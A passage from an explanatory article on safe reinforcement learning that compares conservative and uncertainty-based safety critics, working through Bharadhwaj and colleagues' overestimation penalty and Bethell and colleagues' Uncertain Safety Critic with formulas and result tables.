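Each share is the action's frequency in a given state. With α = 0.5, the value that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, an action's estimate rises by 0.5 if the policy now chooses it twice as often as before. An action chosen as often as before gets no margin, and the estimate for one chosen half as often falls by 0.25. Averaged over the current policy's actions, the change is never negative.

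Unlike the inflation caused by oversampling, this margin depends on how far the policy has moved from its data, so it can protect the agent from an unfamiliar action whose risk the critic underestimates. But it also doesn't shrink in proportion to the risk. If the actual risk is 0.001, adding even 0.05 makes the estimate 51 times the actual risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the threshold to

(1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate)

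The threshold is 0.0002 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, the permitted failure rate is 3 percent and the recent failure rate is 1 percent. If the agent has recently failed more often than permitted, the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

To keep the agent from stopping altogether, the program draws up to 100 candidate actions and chooses the one with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above the threshold. If it always draws all 100, the threshold has no effect on the choice, and the overestimate would matter only if it changed the ranking of the actions or affected the policy's training.

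Their own analysis shows that lowering the stated limit on the failure rate can partly replace the penalty. Apart from sampling error, overestimating the extra risk of the policy's actions by an average of Δ has the same effect in their bound as lowering that limit by Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an average overestimate of 0.0002 is equivalent to lowering the limit from 3 percent to 1 percent. Unlike a lower limit, however, the penalty can single out unfamiliar actions.

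In experiments on five simulated tasks, the method as a whole reduced failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Lowering the permitted failure rate also reduced failures but slowed learning. Some failures remained even when the permitted rate was zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

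It is less clear how much the overestimation contributed. None of the main comparisons removed only the penalty. The closest alternative measured uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 critics, so it differed in more than the penalty. Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also warn that if the overestimate were much larger, no action would pass the threshold and the agent would stop acting.

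### Does overestimating everywhere flatten the risk estimate?

Many agents improve their policies by following the slope of the critic's estimates towards less risky actions. If the estimates are high everywhere, the slope may be too shallow to guide them.

Oversampling has this effect in dangerous situations. The formula for inflated probabilities implies that a small change in the true risk p changes the estimate by

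k / (1 − p + kp)²

times as much. With k = 999, the estimate is 250 times as sensitive as it should be at a true risk of 0.001, but 250 times less sensitive at a true risk of 0.5.

Bethell and colleagues tested whether deliberate overestimation causes a similar problem. They compared an ordinary safety critic, a conservative critic with a penalty like the one above, and their own Uncertain Safety Critic. All the critics sampled stored transitions uniformly, so the experiment did not test the effect of oversampling failures. The critics predicted the total cost of safety violations rather than a failure probability. All the agents used DDPG as their underlying learning algorithm.

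In one driving task with 20 hazards, Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' maps of predicted cost with the correct map. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Error in the map | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the estimates | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Concentration of the hazards | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

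The conservative critic had by far the worst slopes, which supports the claim about flattening, but it was also the best at separating safe areas from unsafe ones. A developer who only needs a yes-or-no veto might therefore prefer it, while one who trains a policy on the critic's slopes would not.

### Caution only where the critic is uncertain

The Uncertain Safety Critic scores each stored action by how strongly the critic's parameters would respond to a small change in that example. A high score means that the critic is uncertain. The penalty grows with the logarithm of this score and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A second step, refinement, moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards the costs of similar examples that the critic is more confident about.

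The table shows the average reward and cost per episode during training, over five runs. The first column lists the cost limits.

| Task and cost limit | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain critic without refinement: reward / cost | Full Uncertain Safety Critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal, 9 hazards (1.0) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.56 / 1.06 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
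| Drive to a goal, 20 hazards (5.0) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.44 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Press a button, easier version (5.0) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.31 / 6.37 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Press a button, harder version (5.0) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.49 / 8.02 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Move a robot arm (5.0) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 0.55 / 3.34 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Run within a speed limit (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 6.64 / 0.62 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

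Compared with the ordinary critic, the conservative critic led to a higher reward in four of the six tasks and a higher cost in four, so blanket overestimation did not simply make the agents more cautious. This may be because estimates that are high everywhere give the agent little reason to prefer safer actions, so it pursues the reward instead. The robot arm is the clearest case of overestimation hurting both reward and safety. But the results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

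Comparing the conservative critic with the uncertain critic without refinement gives a rough idea of the effect of applying caution only where the critic is uncertain. With the uncertain critic, reward was at least as high in every task, but cost was higher in all four driving tasks. Adding refinement then lowered the cost in all six tasks. Limiting caution to uncertain cases therefore seems to have helped the agents earn more reward, while much of the improvement in safety came from refinement.

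Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer safety violations, but this compares their method with an agent that had no safety critic, on the easier button task. Both of the other critics had slightly lower costs than their method on that task. The 83 percent reduction in slope error is relative to the ordinary critic and comes from the single driving task in the first table. Their method also took up to twice as long to train as the others.

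Tests of the finished agents gave further results in favour of overestimation. Over ten runs of the easier button task, the agent with the conservative critic had an average cost of 7.9 and completed the task in 70 percent of runs. The agent with the Uncertain Safety Critic completed every run, but its average cost was 15.9. Both exceeded the limit of 5. A developer who cares much more about avoiding violations than about finishing the task could reasonably choose the conservative critic. The agent with the ordinary critic had no cost on either button task, but it completed only half of the easier runs and none of the harder ones. An agent can therefore become too cautious even without a penalty that raises its estimates.

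The paper's formulas leave some doubt about what the method does. Bethell and colleagues describe a penalty that raises the estimated cost of alternative actions, but minimising the printed formula lowers that estimate and raises the one for recorded actions. The refinement formula also appears to use single-step costs as targets for a critic that predicts total cost. If the code follows the formulas, the results provide little evidence about the benefits of caution with unfamiliar actions.

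A developer who wants to add caution where her model is uncertain should still remove the inflation from oversampling first. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar situation both have an estimated risk of 0.001 after correction, and she multiplies the odds of the unfamiliar one by 10, which raises its estimate to about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.005, the agent avoids only the unfamiliar situation. If she doesn't remove the inflation, and k is 999, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.91, and the agent avoids both.
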